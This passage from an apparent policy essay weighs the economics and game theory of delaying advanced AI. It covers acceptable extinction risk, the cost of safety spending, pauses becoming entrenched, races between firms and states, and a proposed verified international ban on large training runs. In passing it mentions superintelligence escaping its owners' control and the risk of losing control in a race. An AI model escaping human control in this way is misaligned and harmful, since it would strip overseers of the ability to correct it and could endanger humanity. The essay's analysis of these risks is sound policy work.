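Productivity growth in the wider economy has not clearly accelerated yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That rate is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

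One likely reason is that few people save much time with AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 55 percent of American workers did not use AI regularly, while 9 percent accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If those 9 percent each saved ten hours out of a 40-hour week, the total for all workers would be less than 4.5 percent of working time. That gain would be spread over several years, and some of the time saved might not go into extra output.

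Present AI has not yet ended the slowdown, but much of its benefit may still be to come. Even without stronger models, workers who don't use AI could start, and laboratories could build the equipment to test more ideas. These gains would eventually run out if a pause continued, but the pause might end first.

### How much risk growth is worth

If incomes would otherwise stop rising, a technology that could make everyone rich is worth a greater risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated the highest acceptable risk of extinction when the choice is between using advanced AI now and never using it. He assumed that consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent with successful AI. He valued a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on US figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption.

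The result depends mainly on γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 2, life today scores 6 and unlimited wealth would raise the score to 7, making life only a sixth better. When γ is 1, the score can rise without limit as wealth grows.

The table gives Jones's results for an economy that would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. Setting that growth to zero in the same formula gives the results for stagnation.

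| γ | Faster growth only, 2% without AI | Faster growth only, stagnation without AI | AI also halves mortality, 2% without AI | AI also halves mortality, stagnation without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 44% | 57% | 63% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 12% | 29% | 35% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 7.0% | 27% | 30% |

When γ is 2, stagnation more than doubles the acceptable risk, but that risk is still below the 20 percent in the running example. Halving mortality makes a much larger difference, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra wealth does. Medicine is therefore a stronger reason to hurry than economic growth.

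Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen, but the model compares only launching now with never launching. Adding the option to wait, with the running example's risks and γ at 2, gives a best wait of 24 years if the economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year and about 20 years if it stagnates completely from today. Both are shorter than the 30-year wait that is best when only survival counts. If AI also halves mortality, the best wait is 12 years with ordinary growth and 11 with stagnation. Stagnation is therefore a reason to launch one to four years earlier.

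People who value wealth more would hurry more. When γ is 1 and AI does not affect mortality, the best wait is 11 years with ordinary growth and 9 with stagnation.

Growiec and Prettner find a much stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. With γ at 1.5 and AI raising growth to 30 percent a year, they find that society should accept at most a 0.28 percent immediate risk of extinction. They assume baseline growth of 1.75 percent a year without AI, but acknowledge that it could be lower as populations age and research gets harder. Setting baseline growth to zero in their formula would raise the limit only to about 0.38 percent.

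The two papers differ largely because they value life differently. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is barely worth living, and that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption. On Growiec and Prettner's assumptions, people already have more than 99 percent of the well-being that consumption could ever provide, so growth can justify almost no risk. Their 0.28 percent figure is therefore a poor guide for anyone who thinks that poverty still makes many lives much worse than they could be. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and might reasonably accept a larger risk.

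### Paying for safety

Societies can also spend money to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person.

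In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years, and safety spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk of extinction to 0.67 percent. The calculation counts only the interests of people alive today.

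The result is sensitive to how effectively spending reduces the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent of output in 65 percent of the simulations, and zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

Society can also pay for safety by delaying AI and giving up some growth. In most of these simulations, a delay that cost 1 percent of output a year would be affordable if it reduced the risk as much as spending the same amount would. If safety research could use the money immediately, spending might achieve the same reduction with less delay.

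### A pause that becomes a habit

The pause itself could also lead to stagnation. People might get used to refusing AI, regulators might find it safer to say no, and the researchers who knew how to build it might leave the field.

Earlier pauses have ended in different ways. In 1974, molecular biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and work resumed under US government guidelines in 1976. The US government paused funding for certain experiments on dangerous viruses from 2014 to 2017. The European Union, by contrast, approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and two decades later European farmers still grew only one commercially.

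A few cases can't establish how often pauses become permanent, but they suggest why some end and others last. The biologists had a specific safety problem to solve and wanted to continue. European consumers saw little benefit in modified crops, so few pressed for a change. AI already has many users and the backing of large companies, which makes a lasting pause less likely, although a serious accident could change public opinion.

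Suppose each year of waiting carries a 1 percent chance that refusal becomes entrenched. A ten-year pause would then have almost a 10 percent chance of ending in entrenched refusal. The effect on the best launch date depends on how long the refusal would last and how bad it would be. The table uses the running example and counts only humanity's long-term prospects.

| What entrenched refusal would mean | Best wait |
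|---|---|
| No chance of refusal | 30 years |
| A further century without advanced AI, then a launch | 24 years |
| Permanent refusal, with a future half as good as after a successful launch | 13 years |
| Permanent refusal, with a future worth nothing | 7 years |

A century of refusal matters fairly little because humanity would probably survive it and could then launch at very low risk. Permanent refusal matters much more, but it would have to hold in every country and every generation. An agreement could reduce the chance of either outcome by specifying in advance what evidence would end the pause and requiring governments to vote again to extend it.

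## Rivalry and who decides

The launch rule gives the best date for humanity, but Bostrom acknowledges that his models treat the date as a free choice, when companies and governments actually want different dates and none of them has full control.

### Whose survival counts

The hazard in the rule depends on whose survival the decision-maker cares about. A war or coup that humanity would easily survive could destroy a government. Suppose a government in the running example estimates its own risk of destruction at 1 percent a year. Its launch threshold would then be about 9 percent, compared with 1 percent for humanity, so it would launch after 8 years instead of 30. Humanity's chance of success would fall from 96.1 to 90.2 percent.

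Fear can push the threshold much higher. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the running example, a government that believed it had a one in five chance of being destroyed within nine years would launch today, at a 20 percent risk.

Spreading a safety technique can therefore increase the total risk, as the 2021 model behind the launch rule shows. Suppose the transition risk is 16 percent and the government with the 9 percent threshold is ahead, but a treaty will put a more patient international body in charge in five years. The risk is still 9.7 percent when the treaty takes effect, so the government has not launched by then. The new body waits until the risk is 1 percent, and humanity's total risk is 3.7 percent. If researchers instead publish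 a technique that immediately halves the transition risk, the government launches at 8 percent because that is below its threshold.

The technique does harm here only because waiting longer would have been so valuable. If no treaty were coming, the government would launch anyway once the risk fell to 9 percent, and publishing the technique would lower humanity's total risk from 9.6 to 8 percent.

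### Companies that would all prefer to slow down

Companies also compete for customers and profits. Gan models three companies racing for a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any one of them would ruin all three, but each counts only its own loss. In the model, they reach advanced AI in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research, set to serve their joint interests, would extend development to 69 months and lower the risk to 4.1 percent.

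Gan chose the strength of the competition to produce the 18-month race, so the model is not evidence that real companies compete this hard. In such a race, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If companies were only impatient and indifferent to one another's losses, they would accept the delay for a tenth of that reduction. In the model they refuse it because they could lose the prize by waiting a month.

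If one company slows down alone, the others slow down only partly. Safety rules that don't limit speed also achieve less than a common speed limit would. Even if every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. The White House accord of September 2026 requires less than that. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

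### When a state does better to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a game between two states to test the common assumption that a state can only lose by pausing while its rival might race. Each state can race, or it can pause to make its system as safe as possible. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses, but if a racing state wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C.

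If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

If the rival races, it does better to pause when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and B measures the advantage racing gives. The second threshold is higher because a state that pauses alone will probably lose.

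These thresholds create four possible "worlds". The table gives the values of C for each when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and B is 1.5, the paper's value for low technological uncertainty.

| World | What the states do | Evenly matched states | Leader has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Subversion | the leader pauses, the follower races | never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
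| Trust | both pause or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Safe Harmony | both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A safe loss is worth nothing when the winner takes everything, so a C of 1.6 means that the gap in value between a safe loss and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between victory and a safe loss. Leaders who think extinction is hardly worse than domination by a rival will race, while those who think it is ten times worse will pause even if an equal rival races. Between these extremes, each state wants to pause only if it expects the other to pause, so the outcome could depend on inspections.

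Evenly matched states can also sustain a joint pause at a lower C if the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, C can be as low as 0.8. A credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI could therefore make a pause easier to agree on.

The 15 percent risk is a judgment based on surveys with different questions. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 percent, while the estimated chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome in one older survey was 31 percent. If racing carried only a 5 percent risk, C would have to be at least 2.9 for evenly matched states to sustain a joint pause.

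The game also makes pausing look better than it probably is, because in the game a pause removes all the risk and the winner still gets superintelligence. It includes only two states, and according to the paper, adding more would probably leave less room for a pause. It treats each state as a single rational actor, although a president facing an election may care more about the next four years.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry about followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. Governments have far more at stake than people in an experiment, so the result is only suggestive.

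*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes that there is little room for a pause now, but that this room may be growing as concern about AI spreads.

### How much lead there is to spend

A country that is ahead can delay for a while without losing first place. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China by about four to eight months. It estimated that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using American algorithms.

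*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect. In its model, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. Gan takes both the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so the model explains the catch-up estimate but does not confirm it.

Recent reports differ in how they describe the gap between American and Chinese models. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted a researcher who called it "narrow and fragile". Two months later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

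The point at which a country uses its lead matters more than a few months' difference in the lead's length. In the running example, a year of ordinary safety research lowers the transition risk from 20 to 18.1 percent, while six months of the rapid safety progress Bostrom expects once a system is finished would lower it to 13.2 percent.

### Three ways to delay

Bostrom compares three kinds of delay. In the simplest, the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This requires no new regulator, and it can't become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. But it may be too short, and a less careful competitor could take the lead. Bostrom says that it is unclear which developer is ahead now and that the lead is only a few months.

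A national moratorium could last longer and would bind every company in the country. But research might move abroad, underground or into exempt military projects, and badly written rules could create paperwork without reducing the danger. Bostrom adds that a government with exclusive access to powerful AI might use it to seize power. He thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

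Slowing one country can raise the world's total risk. In Gan's model, a monthly risk ceiling or a rule that only older models may help with AI research lowers the leading country's own risk. But both rules slow development mostly near its end, when systems are very capable and the rival can catch up, so the total risk rises.

The AI Futures Project still favours a slowdown by the United States alone if China won't agree to a deal. American companies are poorly protected against theft by other states, so China might steal the models they race to build. A slowdown would give China less to copy, and companies could use the time to improve security. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again.

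An international prohibition could last for years or decades. If inspectors could also check military sites, it would avoid some of the dangers of a national moratorium, but the danger of cheating, and of conflict over it, would remain. A prohibition that worked everywhere might also never end, because development would have stopped everywhere. And a body strong enough to enforce it might become the basis of a worldwide tyranny.

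Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement. If the United States and China were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close to being built, neither could pause alone without falling behind, but they could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors would check that the biggest data centres were idle.

### The case for a verified agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, estimate how much time different measures would gain. An American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and an agreement between the two countries that did not bind others would probably gain a couple of years. They argue that neither delay is long enough, so they propose a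 coalition led by the United States and China that would eventually include nearly every country.

The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is less than developers used for some existing models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. People could continue to use existing AI systems and build specialised ones, such as self-driving cars.

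The most controversial part is a ban on research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run small enough to need no approval could match a run today that used more than twice the banned amount. They expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the skills for such research, so interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protection could help enforce the ban.

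Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would forgo some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also admit that the agreement could help authoritarian governments, but they think the present race carries a greater danger of authoritarianism because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument is strongest if superintelligence would obey its owners. If it would escape their control, as Scher and colleagues fear, the main reason to stop is the risk of extinction.

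To keep a ban from becoming permanent, they suggest conditions for ending it, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and wide agreement that the methods work on superintelligence. But governments would still have to decide when these conditions had been met, and could keep asking for more evidence.

Cheating may become easier as the agreement ages. In Gan's model, companies keep adding chips during a pause. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but one that broke it after two years would need only 5.7 months. The leader therefore has less time to respond as the pause goes on, and deterring a secret project requires more monitoring. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but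 it would fail from the start if monitoring cost twice as much.

These figures depend on how much Gan assumes each country values winning, but they are a reason to worry about the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan. Limiting the growth in chips would delay the problem. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips but not destroying them, and they acknowledge that a country breaking the agreement might need little time to build superintelligence. If the existing chips and the factories that make them were gone, it might need a decade or more.

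### Choosing between policies

A policy that is less likely to work can be the worse choice even if its launch date is ideal and the alternative's is poor. Suppose the leading country in the running example can either delay its launch by one year, which uses up its lead, or seek a 30-year agreement. The one-year delay gives humanity an 81.8 percent chance of success, and the agreement gives 96.1 percent if it holds. If it fails, suppose a secret project launches in haste with a 40 percent transition risk. Seeking the agreement is then better only if it is at least 60 percent likely to hold.

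If good inspections caught the secret project early, so that failure only returned the world to today's 20 percent risk, the agreement would need just an 11 percent chance of holding. But even an agreement certain to hold would be worse than the one-year delay if it had more than about a one in six chance of creating a permanent tyranny that destroyed 90 percent of the future's value.

Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for the 30-year agreement they propose, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence and openness. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports one such step. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the two leaders' September meeting also began a formal dialogue on AI but did not resolve their countries' competition over technology.

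For now, the launch rule is more useful for comparing policies than for choosing a date. Governments can compare a company's short delay, a national slowdown and a limited deal with China by estimating how long each would last, how much safety work it would allow, and what would happen if it failed. They can also improve their later options. Better inspection methods, for example, could make a much longer wait possible, though they would not lower the transition risk by themselves.
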